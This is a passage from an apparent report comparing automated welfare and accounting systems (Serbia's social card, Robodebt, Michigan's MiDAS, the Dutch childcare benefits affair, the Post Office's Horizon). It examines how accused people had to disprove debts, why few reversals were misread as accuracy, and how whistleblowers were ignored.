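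Recipients had filed only 1,818 appeals by the spring of 2026, about three for every hundred people in A 11's total. This is weak evidence that the other decisions were right, because people had 15 days to appeal, and many had no lawyer and did not know what the register contained.

A 11 asked the Constitutional Court to review the law in April 2022, supported by a joint legal opinion from Amnesty International and other organisations. The court had not ruled by June 2026. A 11 has also been trying since 2022 to obtain the register's algorithm and source code. According to A 11 Initiative's *The continuing saga*, the ministry refused, saying they were a trade secret, subject to copyright and too sensitive to release safely. Serbia's information commissioner annulled that refusal twice and told the ministry that to keep the code secret, it must explain why secrecy was necessary in a democratic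 society. A 11 appealed again in April 2024, received no decision, and went to court over the delay in March 2025. In June 2026 it said the algorithm was still undisclosed.

Serbia's state auditors examined the system in August 2024. They found that the ministry lacked staff to manage it, had no plan for a system failure, and had not properly limited what the maintenance contractor could see. Correcting these serious faults would not let social workers remove a scrapped car from the register.

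### What the worker could see, alter and be blamed for

Social workers in Serbia said they feared punishment. For the other three systems, the last column of this table is inferred from how the authorities organised the work.

| Place | What the worker could see | What she could alter | What she could be blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | One task and the documents attached to the file | The result of that task | Missing a deadline |
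| Arkansas | The person at home, but not how the software used the answers | The answers, but not the hours | Recording a wrong answer |
| Rotterdam | The client and the file, but not how her notes affected the score | Her notes and the outcome of an investigation, but not the ranking | A poor investigation |
| Serbia | The register's data and any proof the recipient brought | The decision on paper, but not the data | Overriding a notification, or following a wrong one |

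The Arkansas nurse had the best evidence because she met the person who needed care, but she had lost the power to act on it. The Indiana worker had more formal power, since she could refuse an application, but she often lacked crucial information, such as a phone call another worker had taken.

In Serbia, the ministry's account could put the social worker at fault whatever she did. A woman Amnesty International calls Mirjana lost her assistance in 2023 after a human rights group gave her 20,000 dinars towards her daughter's funeral and the register counted the gift as income. She won on her second appeal, after months without support. The ministry told Amnesty International that data errors were impossible and that Mirjana had lost her assistance because of "a social worker error".

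## What people had to do to contest a debt or accusation

When staff could not correct an error, or did not try, accused people had to correct it themselves. They usually had a few weeks to find evidence that the authority could have obtained more easily, and if they failed, the authority treated its own figure as correct.

### Robodebt: ten weeks to correct one debt

A woman Glenn calls Ms D had worked casually for three employers in 2014–15 while receiving varying amounts of unemployment benefit. On 29 September 2016 she received a letter about a discrepancy in her income. She had kept her payslips, tax return and a diary of her hours, so she was better prepared than most. But the portal seemed to require her only to confirm her employers and annual pay, and she could not work out how to enter what she had earned each fortnight. She accepted the annual figures and got a debt of A$2,203.24.

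On 3 November Ms D asked online for a reassessment. She said a text message arrived at 2 a.m. the next day, telling her that the decision stood. She took her payslips to a Centrelink office, and on 14 November a specialist used them to reduce the debt by about 85 per cent, to A$332.21. A review officer confirmed that amount on 8 December, ten weeks after the first letter. Ms D still did not understand why the original debt had been wrong, but DHS maintained that it had explained the debt adequately.

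The first letter gave people 21 days to respond, but it did not mention that they could extend the deadline, and it left out the compliance team's phone number. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Commission's overview, DHS staff omitted the number to force people online. The letter said "You need to tell us", but DHS had not issued it as a formal notice under its legal powers to demand information. DHS could therefore raise debts against people for ignoring a letter they may have had no legal duty to answer.

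The main difficulty was getting old payslips. The reviews went back five years or more, but DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or changed their payroll systems, and others had paid in cash. A few employers were former partners who had been violent. Some people did not want a former employer to know they had been on benefits. DHS told Glenn that it had always accepted bank statements when nothing else was available, but several people complained that its staff had insisted on payslips.

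Five of Glenn's cases show how much a debt could shrink once someone examined the real earnings:

| Person | First demand | After reassessment | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 | Could not find where to enter fortnightly pay |
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 | One employer had closed and another had archived its records |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 | Letters went to an online account she had set up only for Medicare |
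| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 | Letters went to her parents' address, where she no longer lived |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 | Employer had closed; he had confirmed the correct annual total online |

DHS demanded a total of A$14,723 from these five people, who together owed A$1,717 by its own later calculations. All five had complained to the Ombudsman, so the table can't be used to estimate the error in a typical debt.

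Before telling a person that she had a debt, the portal asked whether any personal factors had affected her ability to declare her income correctly. If she answered "no" or did not answer, the software added a 10 per cent penalty to any debt. Someone who had declared everything correctly and did not yet know of the debt would naturally answer "no".

DHS could start collecting a debt before it had finished checking it. Ms C asked for a reassessment on 2 November 2016. On 9 December a collection agency demanded the full A$4,386.09 at once, and she eventually agreed to pay A$500 immediately and then A$80 each week. The first payment nearly covered what DHS later decided she owed. DHS collected from current recipients by reducing their benefits, and it could seize former recipients' tax refunds.

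The private debt collectors had reason to press hard because they earned more when they recovered more. *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024) reports that the government paid three firms A$11.6 million in commission between 2015 and 2021. A Senate committee heard that some collectors threatened to seize people's assets or wages, which they had no power to do. One firm, Probe Group, told a Senate inquiry that its contract measured "recovery performance" (Parliament of Australia).

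### Michigan: guilty after ten days

Claimants flagged by MiDAS had ten days to answer a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who sued the state, told Bridge Magazine that one of the seven possible answers to the second question was "I needed the money", and that the system automatically treated anyone who chose it as fraudulent. An honest person who had just lost her job could easily choose that answer.

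Many claimants never saw the questions that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency sent them about suspected fraud. The agency often posted the questions to online accounts that people had stopped using when they went back to work. Its automated system, MiDAS, examined claims from as far back as 2007, so a notice could arrive years after the last payment. A claimant who missed the deadline to answer had 30 days to protest the resulting finding of fraud, but the notice of that finding might go to the same unused account.

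Jason Doss, a car worker, told Bridge Magazine that he learned of his case in March 2015, when part of his pay was missing. He had closed his online account years earlier and said he had received nothing by post, although he had updated his address whenever he moved. When he got through to the agency, staff could tell him only that he owed US$84,000. He said he had already successfully defended his claim to those benefits before a judge. The state took a quarter of each pay cheque, which came to more than US$14,000 by February 2017.

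Even people who saw a notice could not tell what they had to disprove. According to Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, the notice typically listed the overpayment, the penalty, the interest and the total, but did not describe what the person was accused of doing.

Kevin Grifka, an electrician, worked out the problem himself. He had earned US$9,407.13 in one quarter before his employer laid him off. Averaged over 13 weeks, that made it look as if he had earned about US$724 every week, even in the weeks when he earned nothing and claimed benefits. He took his pay stubs and a layoff notice from his union to the agency's Lansing office three times and spoke to three employees, who told him to fill in more paperwork. The state took his tax refund of about US$8,500 in 2015 and returned the money that summer, after he found a lawyer.

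Winning could also be expensive. Robert Nevins, who drove heavy equipment for the city of Lansing, got back US$6,000 in seized wages but paid US$2,000 in legal fees. Shortly before his hearing, he received another fraud finding at his address, this one in the name of a stranger, who may never have seen it.

A finding of fraud also kept people who could not pay from getting help. Nancy DeRocco asked the agency for a hardship waiver, but it refused because her debt was "established due to fraud", which she denied. She filed for bankruptcy in October 2015, and the court reduced the balance to just over US$3,300. When Bridge Magazine spoke to her in 2017, she still did not know what she had supposedly done.

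### The Netherlands: missing papers and a label

A Dutch parent might first notice that her monthly childcare benefit had stopped. The tax office did not always explain why. It asked her for the contract with the childcare provider, the provider's annual statement and proof that she had paid her share. Some parents sent all of these and then received another request for the same papers. Others received a decision that their evidence was insufficient, without being told which document was missing.

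A parent had six weeks to object to the decision, but the office often replied long after its legal deadline. While she waited, she had to pay the provider herself or give up the childcare, and perhaps her job. Some parents later asked for their files to find out why the office had suspected them, and in December 2019 some received files in which officials had blacked out page after page.

The label of "intent or gross negligence" had its worst effects when a parent tried to repay. The office normally offered 24 monthly instalments, which would be €375 a month on the €9,000 debt from the earlier example. A parent who could not afford this could ask for a personal plan based on her income, and the office generally stopped pursuing any remaining debt after two years. If she could afford €100 a month, she would pay €2,400 in total.

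The label took this option away, so she still owed the full €9,000. The office would also refuse to join a voluntary settlement with her other creditors, which could make the whole settlement fail. Many parents learned they had the label only when the office refused them a plan. As with DeRocco's fraud finding in Michigan, an untested accusation made the debt harder to cope with.

### Horizon: pay, or sign that the money is there

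A subpostmaster with a Horizon shortfall had to deal with it at the end of the trading period, usually four or five weeks, because she could not start the next period until she had completed the branch accounts. From 2005 the software let her pay the difference with her own cash or a cheque or, for larger sums, "settle centrally", which moved the amount to an account of what she owed the Post Office. She could phone to dispute it, but Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon itself had no option for recording a dispute. A subpostmaster who thought the figure was wrong therefore had to enter it as if she accepted it.

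A subpostmaster could not properly investigate an alleged shortfall. The branch terminal kept transactions for about two months at most and did not show the audit data held by Fujitsu. If the Post Office suspended her, she lost her pay and her access to the branch and any paper records she had left there.

Some subpostmasters could not afford to cover the shortage shown by the software and feared losing their branch if they reported it. They declared that the cash was there so that they could open the next morning. This gave the Post Office evidence of false accounting, even when the software was wrong and no money was missing.

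The Post Office often charged subpostmasters with theft and then offered to drop the charge if they admitted false accounting and repaid the money. Jo Hamilton accepted such an offer and avoided prison. Seema Misra admitted false accounting but denied theft and went to trial in 2010. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. The loss in her case was about twice as large as in Hamilton's, so the plea may not fully explain the difference in their sentences. Still, a defendant deciding whether to fight could reasonably fear prison, and her lawyer could not promise that she would win without Fujitsu's data.

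Fighting a civil claim was also financially risky. Lee Castleton refused to pay a shortfall of about £25,000 and defended himself in the High Court without a lawyer. He lost, and the order to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

### When no answer counted as proof

A benefits agency can reasonably ask about a discrepancy. Glenn thought so, and DHS had done it for years before Robodebt. The injustice came from what the authorities inferred when the answer was late, incomplete or missing.

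| Case | What was missing | What the authority concluded | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Earnings for each fortnight | The person had earned the same amount throughout | The letter had gone to an old address |
| MiDAS | A reply to the questionnaire | The claimant had committed fraud | The notice was in an unused account |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Proof of payment or another document | The parent was entitled to nothing | The office had lost it or had not said what it needed |
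| Horizon | A recorded dispute | The subpostmaster owed the shortfall | The software had no way to record one |

Silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, of whom 500 owe something, and 60 per cent of each group do not reply. Of the 600 silent people, 300 owe nothing, the same proportion as in the original 1,000, so the agency has learned nothing from the silence. If it raises a debt against all 600, it makes 300 false demands. If the people who owe nothing are less likely to reply, perhaps because they stopped claiming years ago and have since moved, a larger share of the demands will be false.

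None of the authorities appears to have measured why people did not respond. A Senate committee criticised DHS in the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations* for not making sure that addresses were current before it wrote to people, and for assuming that anyone who did not reply was refusing to cooperate. DHS had a warning from its 2015 pilot, in which most people did not get in touch. The Royal Commission thought many had not received the letter, had not understood it, or believed that their dealings with Centrelink had ended long ago.

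Joel Townsend, who directs the law clinics at Monash University, told the Australian legal magazine LSJ that Robodebt had shifted the onus of proof from Centrelink to recipients, many of whom would inevitably be unable to meet it. This reversed burden of proof also removed a check on the system, because an agency that has to prove a debt must look at the underlying records and may then find its own mistake. Without that check, the agency finds the mistake only if the recipient has the records, time and confidence to show it.

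### The harm to individuals

The debts caused harm beyond the repayments. Ms C wrote to the Minister for Social Services in January 2017 that she had missed shifts because of hours on the phone to Centrelink, had lost her job, and was having suicidal thoughts. DHS offered her a social worker nearly three weeks later. Its system for identifying vulnerable people who needed help from staff was designed to assess whether they could look for work, so it could easily miss someone who had left benefits before becoming ill, or whom the debt itself had made ill.

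Statistics Netherlands initially counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the Dutch authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020. Many people took this number as a measure of the damage done by the tax office, but when the agency later compared these families with similar ones, it found no sign that the affair had made such placements more likely. The comparison used averages, so it does not rule out that debt contributed to the separation of particular families.

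In the first volume of his report, Sir Wyn Williams wrote that at least 13 people, six of them former subpostmasters, may have taken their own lives because of Horizon. He could not make a definitive finding about the cause in every case, but he considered it a real possibility that Horizon was responsible. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

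The Robodebt Royal Commission found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was confident there had been others, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. One of the dead was Rhys Cauzzo, 28. Collectors were pursuing him over a debt of about A$17,000, and sent him six letters and called him 13 times in the weeks before he died in January 2017 (The New Daily, 2023). DHS later reduced the debt to zero.

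The Commission's report, quoted in AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, acknowledged that each death may have prompted an internal review of that person's case. But neither DHS nor DSS responded by substantively reviewing how the scheme raised debts.

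## Complaints and helpline calls that were not treated as evidence

Each person who disputed a debt or an accusation was also reporting a possible fault in the system behind it. The authorities received thousands of these reports, many about the same error, but staff usually treated each one as a problem with one person's file. They either corrected the figure or refused to, then closed the case. Managers could then cite the small number of overturned decisions as proof that the rest were right.

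### How few reversals can look like accuracy

An illustrative example shows what is wrong with that reasoning. Suppose an agency accuses 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 are innocent. A tenth of the innocent people contest the accusation, and 80 per cent of those succeed. Nobody who is guilty wins. The number of reversals is

10,000 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 560.

Reversals make up 5.6 per cent of the 10,000 accusations, so an agency that counts the rest as correct can claim 94.4 per cent accuracy. The true figure is 30 per cent, and 6,440 innocent people still have an accusation against them. Even if all 10,000 were innocent, the same rates would produce 800 reversals, and the agency could claim 92 per cent accuracy.

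In 2019, Stuart Robert, Australia's Minister for Human Services, said that 99.2 per cent of Robodebt debts were correct. He explained in September that people had overturned only 0.8 per cent on appeal. According to the Royal Commission's analysis, reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices, the Commission could get a figure as low as 0.8 per cent only by counting debts changed by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and ignoring the roughly 16 per cent that the department's own staff had revised. The 99.2 per cent he called correct also included the debts of people who had not been able to seek a review. In an earlier interview, he had said that the department had reviewed and confirmed the other 99.2 per cent, which was untrue. He told the Commission that his "strong personal view" had been that averaging produced incorrect debts.

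### Robodebt: busy signals and #NotMyDebt

Many people could not get through to complain. Between July 2016 and April 2017, Centrelink answered 17.9 million calls, while callers abandoned another 6.0 million and heard a busy signal 42.0 million times, according to figures published by the Parliament of Australia. The average wait was 16 minutes overall and 30 minutes on the employment services line, where callers heard more than seven busy signals for every call answered.

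| Period | Busy signals |
|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 13.7 million |
| 2014–15 | 22 million |
| 2015–16 | 29 million |
| July 2016 to April 2017 | 42 million |

The oldest figure comes from an audit reported in The Canberra Times' *Centrelink leaves 26 million calls unanswered*, and the next two come from iTnews' *Centrelink investigating DoS attacks after 42 million calls get blocked*. The number of blocked calls had already risen by about 60 per cent in 2014–15, before DHS began large-scale Robodebt reviews in July 2015, so Robodebt can't explain all of the increase. Centrelink's lines also served pensioners, carers and families. DHS suspected that automatic redialling apps and some malicious callers had inflated the total. This was worth checking, since one person who redials ten times can produce ten busy signals. But a blocked call leaves no record of what the caller wanted to say, so DHS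 could not learn from these calls whether its debts were wrong.

Getting through to Centrelink did not always help. When the advocate for the woman with a brain injury asked about the calls demanding repayment, staff first said they were probably a scam and she should ignore them, according to the Senate report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022). It took two more calls before staff admitted that the demands were Centrelink's own.

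People had more success comparing their cases with each other. By the run-up to Christmas 2016, DHS was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Recipients began describing their debts on social media under the hashtag #NotMyDebt, and volunteers collected their stories on a website. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, heard from many distressed constituents. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), he says he raised the problem in public, with ministers and with the Ombudsman as early as 2016.

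The people who posted or wrote to Wilkie had chosen to come forward, so their accounts could not show what share of all debts was wrong, but they could reveal a common cause. If many people had worked for part of a year and then received a debt for the rest of it, a reader could reasonably suspect that DHS was spreading their pay over the wrong fortnights. Officials who read one complaint at a time could more easily put it down to a missing payslip or a confusing letter.

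### January 2017: complaints as a media problem

By January 2017 the complaints were national news. On 2 January, Malisa Golightly of DHS asked colleagues for a "fact check" of a report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, and for a strategy to "reinforce the Government's message". Two days later Christian Porter, the acting Minister for Human Services, wanted more information about averaging and background on two recipients due to appear on television. Both exchanges appear in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report.

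Karen Harfield, the DHS manager in charge of the rollout, testified that at about this time she proposed declaring a "major incident". This would have let the department reconsider whether the programme's original assumptions still held. She said that Golightly angrily dismissed the idea. Golightly had died and could not give her side, but other officers who had worked under her described her management in similar terms. An email from 7 January gives a slightly better impression of her, because she asked not only for data to "prove the system is working" but also for data that might indicate a problem.

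That weekend the journalist Peter Martin explained the averaging error in *The Sydney Morning Herald*. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister, sent the article to Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services. Tudge called it the "clearest critique" but told Turnbull that the department did not simply average people's income. Tudge's adviser had wrongly told him that morning that the tax office supplied income for every fortnight. By the next day Tudge was asking how the system could find a discrepancy when it presumably often had no fortnightly figures.

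He could have followed that question to the fault, but he concentrated on making the system easier to use, for example by letting people enter their take-home pay from bank statements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission points out that most complaints at this stage concerned poor communication and the difficulty of responding. Recipients could see the letters, the portal and the phone queue, but many did not know that DHS had averaged their pay. A manager who sorted complaints by subject would therefore have found a communication problem but not the averaging problem, which she could have found only by looking up how DHS had calculated each complainant's debt.

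Tudge's office also tried to discredit the complainants. Rachelle Miller, then his media adviser, told the Royal Commission that he had requested the Centrelink file of every person who appeared in the media, according to SBS. The New Daily's *‘Shut this story down’* (2023) reports her evidence that the office gave journalists selected details from people's files to "correct the record".

In one case, DHS and the minister's office released information about a named person who had written an opinion piece about a Centrelink debt. The debt had not come from Robodebt. Miller said that fewer people spoke to the media afterwards, "which was the intention". The Royal Commission acknowledged there might have been other reasons for the drop but thought the release was largely responsible.

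Tudge's office looked for "legitimate debts", preferably large ones, to give to the press, and did not publicise cases in which DHS had made a mistake. On 26 January *The Australian* ran an article based on information from his office, and he praised the story on radio without disclosing its source. The Royal Commission called his use of recipients' information an abuse of power. According to AAP, it also found that DHS executives had put controlling the narrative ahead of concerns about fairness and legality.

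*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, criticised the government for resisting change despite "unequivocal evidence" of systemic problems. The Royal Commission later recommended that the government consider a customer experience reference group to tell it what people on income support were experiencing. Such a group might have noticed the averaging problem early, though it could not have measured how many debts were wrong.

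### Horizon: "nobody else has this problem"

Subpostmasters had two main helplines, one run by the Post Office for questions about branch business and one run by Fujitsu for technical faults. An unexplained shortfall could belong to either, because it might come from a clerk's mistake or from the software. Staff on the Post Office helpline could treat it as a mistake in the branch, while Fujitsu's staff could look for a known fault, find none and send the caller back. Both could then close their calls without anyone having explained the loss.

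Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office later bankrupted, rang the helplines 91 times in early 2004 about his shortfalls. A Fujitsu engineer examined his records that February, saw no sign of a software problem and closed the call. The Post Office still treated the losses as his responsibility.

The Post Office also told callers that nobody else was having problems. It had said this to each of the seven subpostmasters whose stories the trade magazine Computer Weekly published in 2009. The magazine's article *IT worker evidence reveals a toxic Post Office IT helpdesk* describes this investigation, a sudden increase in reports of unexplained shortfalls after Horizon was introduced, and a former worker's evidence that the helpdesk discriminated against subpostmasters.

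Some helpline staff may have believed what they said about other branches. The Dalmellington bug, for example, affected only 88 of more than 11,000 branches in five years. Most of those 88 would have seen it once, and a helpline worker might never have taken two calls about it. Only a search of every branch's records could show that the fault kept recurring, and Fujitsu did not do one until 2015.

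Being told that Horizon worked for everyone else made subpostmasters more likely to blame themselves or their staff, and gave them little reason to look for others in the same position. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, they did not form a national campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, until 2009, ten years after the roll-out began. Robodebt's victims found each other within months because DHS had written to so many of them at once.

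The people who built Horizon could have told the helplines to take callers more seriously. Anthony Oppenheim, a former finance director of ICL Pathway, told the inquiry that subpostmasters who struggled to balance their accounts should have had "the benefit of the doubt", according to Computer Weekly. He also thought that the faults reported before the roll-out should have delayed it.

### Michigan and the Netherlands: staff who could not explain the decision

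After the job cuts at Michigan's UIA, state auditors found that most calls to its customer service lines had gone unanswered. Reaching an employee did not always help. Three employees gave the electrician Kevin Grifka more paperwork. Any of them could have asked whether the agency had also averaged the wages of other people who had lost a job mid-quarter.

Dutch parents who phoned the tax office often reached someone who could see that their benefit had stopped but not why. Sometimes, though, a single complaint made the pattern obvious. The Almere nursery's complaint concerned families almost all of foreign origin, which gave any official who read it enough reason to ask how the office had chosen them.

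### Totals that should have prompted a check

Michigan made about 62,800 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015, or roughly 2,850 a month. After MiDAS began, the number of people suspected of fraud rose to about five times the earlier average, although unemployment was falling. The increase could have meant that the new system was better at finding fraud, since the Auditor General had criticised the agency for missing overpayments, or that it was accusing innocent people. Managers could not tell which from the total alone.

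The Post Office had a similar warning. It obtained six convictions using Horizon data in 2000, 41 in 2001 and 64 in 2002. Between 2000 and 2014 it prosecuted an average of about one subpostmaster a week. The early increase is less striking than it looks, because Horizon was still being rolled out and there could be no convictions based on its data before it arrived. A fairer comparison would be the number of prosecutions per branch over missing money, with or without Horizon data, before and after the roll-out.

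Prosecutions of subpostmasters stayed high for more than a decade after the Post Office introduced Horizon, even as the network shrank by about a third. If Horizon had been exposing theft that paper accounts had hidden, prosecutions should probably have risen at first and then fallen, as the Post Office removed dishonest subpostmasters and the others learned that they would be caught. The sustained prosecutions do not prove the software was at fault, but they are hard to reconcile with a one-off discovery of old thefts.

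### Do people who owe money complain too?

Officials can reasonably object that complaints are a poor measure of error, because people who really owe money also complain. The earlier example can test this. Suppose that a tenth of the guilty people also contest the accusation, and all of them lose. Compare the agency that is right 30 per cent of the time with one that really is right 94.4 per cent of the time:

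| Of 10,000 accusations | 30% correct | 94.4% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges by innocent people | 700 | 56 |
| Challenges by guilty people | 300 | 944 |
| All challenges | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversals | 560 | about 45 |
| Share of challenges that succeed | 56% | about 4.5% |

Both agencies receive 1,000 challenges, so the officials are right that accuracy can't be judged from the number of complaints here, but the outcomes are very different. An agency that loses more than half of its contested cases has a strong reason to check the uncontested ones. In the sample of childcare files described earlier, the Dutch tax office accepted 97 of the 148 objections and requests for revision (about 66 per cent).

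The objection also applies to the absence of complaints. If guilty people complain and innocent people often don't, an agency can't assume that an uncontested debt is correct, but Robert's 99.2 per cent figure depended on that assumption.

Even the success rate is an imperfect guide, because people with good evidence may be more likely to contest an accusation. To avoid this problem, the agency could have drawn a random sample of 100 cases from all its accusations, including those against people who had paid or never replied, and given them to officers with no savings target. For Robodebt and MiDAS, the officers would have asked employers when the person earned the money. For Horizon, they would have compared Fujitsu's full audit data with records held outside the branch. They would have counted unresolved cases separately instead of assuming the accused was guilty.

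If 94.4 per cent of the accusations were correct, the officers would expect to find five or six mistakes in the 100 cases. If only 30 per cent were correct, they would expect about 70, give or take nine. Checking 20 cases would probably be enough to distinguish the two rates, since the officers would expect about one mistake at the higher rate and 14 at the lower. At the hypothetical A$500 a check used earlier, 100 checks would cost A$50,000, a tiny fraction of the A$1.2 billion that DHS had hoped to save.

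The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry urged DHS to test a large sample. Data61, a government research body, did some work on error rates that year, but The Mandarin reported that the Royal Commission found it of limited use. In Michigan, a random sample of 100 automatic findings from MiDAS's first months would probably have shown an error rate within about five percentage points of the 93 per cent that the state found in 2016.

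## Staff and outsiders who warned that the systems were wrong

Even without drawing a sample, managers could have learned of the errors from people who had seen many cases. Some of these people worked for the authority or its contractor, while others compared cases from outside. Most got a reply, but the people who replied seldom checked whether the warnings were right.

### Robodebt: an email to the head of the department

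Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, in February 2017 because she thought Campbell was getting false information about Robodebt. Taylor alleged that Centrelink was effectively "stealing" from its customers, according to The Northern Daily Leader. She described a dramatic change in how staff assessed income, although the 2015 Cabinet proposal had promised that this would not change.

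Campbell told the Royal Commission that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had referred them to the "relevant line area". She did not send them to the department's lawyers. Taylor was warning that Campbell had been misled about the scheme, and the managers who ran it were the most likely source of the misleading information. That made them the wrong people to assess the warning, though they would have been the right people to ask about a confusing form. Campbell could not investigate every staff complaint herself, but she could have passed the email on to the Ombudsman's office, which was investigating Robodebt at the time.

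The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired that July from a public service she considered callously indifferent to the people it served. She told her story to the Royal Commission in December 2022. A later disciplinary inquiry found that Campbell had breached the public service code of conduct 12 times, and The New Daily (2024) reports that her failings included not responding sufficiently to whistleblower complaints. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which considered the narrower question of whether she had acted corruptly, cleared her in 2026.

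Other staff besides Taylor objected. Jeannie-Marie Blake, another frontline worker, also gave evidence to the Royal Commission about staff concerns. The Community and Public Sector Union, which represents DHS employees, told the Senate inquiry in 2017 that its members had warned managers about the scheme. Managers could suspect the union of exaggerating the need for staff because it was also campaigning against job cuts, but they could easily have checked its members' account of the work officers no longer did.

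One warning came from the tax office, whose data DHS needed to run Robodebt. In 2017 Tyson Fawcett, a director there, asked DHS to "cease and desist" from using tax data until it had given an assurance about how it used them. DHS insisted that the programme continue, according to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022). The scheme went on for another two years.

### Horizon: what the support engineers knew

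Richard Roll investigated Horizon faults in a Fujitsu support team in Bracknell from 2001 to 2004. In *Witness Statement of Richard Roll*, he recalled that software faults had caused false shortfalls and that engineers often connected to branch systems remotely to deal with problems. If the team could not find the cause of a discrepancy that a subpostmaster had reported, it told its superiors, and the assumption was that the subpostmaster was to blame.

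In 2015, eleven years after leaving Fujitsu, Roll told the BBC programme *Panorama* that the company's staff could secretly alter branch accounts. The Post Office tried to stop or delay the broadcast by smearing subpostmasters and sending legal threats to the programme's expert sources, according to the BBC's *Whistleblower testifies in Post Office scandal*. Roll then gave evidence for the subpostmasters in their group action, *Bates v Post Office*.

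Stephen Parker, who ran the Horizon support team, replied for Fujitsu. Roll had described a counter that could not communicate with the central server at all. Parker answered in the *Second witness statement of Stephen Paul Parker* that transactions stuck on a counter could cause a discrepancy only in "very limited circumstances", because an engineer would visit the branch and make sure the other counters received them. He had first said that engineers inserted transactions remotely through a central server. After Roll explained how they could do it through a branch's own counter, Parker asked colleagues who had done this and conceded that it was possible.

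Roll was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and he had worked only on the first version of Horizon. These were good reasons to check his account, and when Parker asked colleagues, they confirmed its most important point. The Post Office could have asked Fujitsu the same question before it prosecuted anyone.

### Alan Bates and the subpostmasters

Alan Bates ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales. Soon after the Post Office installed Horizon there in 2000, the accounts showed a shortfall of about £6,000. Bates traced much of it to duplicated entries but could not get the data he needed to explain the rest. He refused to accept liability for losses he could not investigate, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. An internal document later shown to the public inquiry described him as "unmanageable" and claimed that he struggled with accounting.

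Bates kept writing to journalists and politicians, and in 2009 he helped form the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Its members could show that many branches had unexplained losses, but without Fujitsu's data they could not show which fault had caused each loss.

In May 2010 Bates asked to meet Ed Davey, the minister responsible for postal affairs. Davey replied that a meeting would serve no useful purpose because the government left operational matters to the Post Office. They met that October, but the government kept relying on the Post Office's assurances. Pressure from the Alliance and sympathetic members of parliament later led the Post Office to appoint the forensic accountants Second Sight.

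### The Netherlands: an official who followed the law

Pierre Niessen handled objections at the Dutch tax office in Oss until he retired in May 2016. His unit dealt with interest charged on benefit debts. People who objected to the interest had a right to a formal decision on their arguments and a notice that they could appeal to a court within six weeks.

Many people who objected did not get a decision. Staff registered their letters as objections, replied with a standard letter as if to a request for information, and then recorded the objections as dealt with. The standard letter did not mention the right to appeal. In sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), Niessen described how he had discovered the problem. A woman asked why she had to pay interest on a debt when nobody had yet decided her objection to it.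 He asked the responsible department for a copy of its decision, found that there was none, and cancelled the interest.

The accounting firm KPMG later investigated his complaints for the finance ministry. KPMG's *Rapportage inzake feitenonderzoek melding misstand N* (2021) describes a backlog of about 10,000 objections when the unit began in 2010, and temporary staff with little relevant experience. Some people who objected to the interest were disputing an earlier decision, such as the office's figure for their income, which the unit had no authority to change. Staff expected to reject these objections because the interest was usually correct, and they thought a quick letter would help people more than a formal rejection. But a formal rejection would have told people how to take their case to a judge, and the unit could have forwarded their arguments to the department that had made the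 earlier decision.

Niessen refused to use the standard letters and raised the matter again and again. KPMG found these replies:

| Date | Who replied | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | A director or deputy director | Niessen seemed to want to bring about "world peace" on his own and should set himself a more manageable task |
| January 2014 | A manager | The office should indeed follow the law, and he hoped it would |
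| July 2014 | A colleague | The problem was already known, but there was no budget for a lasting solution |
| November 2014 | A colleague | The practice had ended and the matter was closed |
| February 2015 | Human resources and a manager for technical and legal standards | He could contribute to a digital suggestion box |
| March 2016 | The director of the benefits department | Debt collection was not his responsibility |
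| November 2016 | The head of the tax office | He would not reply any more, and a compliance officer would get in touch |
| January 2017 | The compliance officer | He could do nothing for Niessen |

The July 2014 reply confirmed in writing that staff were not handling every objection correctly. The office already agreed with Niessen about the facts, but he still had to persuade someone to spend money on correcting the problem.

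Some former colleagues told KPMG that Niessen phoned them repeatedly, sometimes several times a day, and that it was hard to get to the core of his complaints. They said the office had given him a single contact person to save other staff time, though Niessen did not recognise this arrangement. He may well have been difficult to deal with, but his December 2013 email gave three examples of objections treated as requests for information, which a manager could have checked without speaking to him.

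He told the parliamentary inquiry that he had ended up working "on an island", suffered burnout and had lasting physical complaints. Younger colleagues had told him he was right, but they had only just got their jobs and would not risk them. He said no one agreed with the practice, but they carried it out because it was an order.

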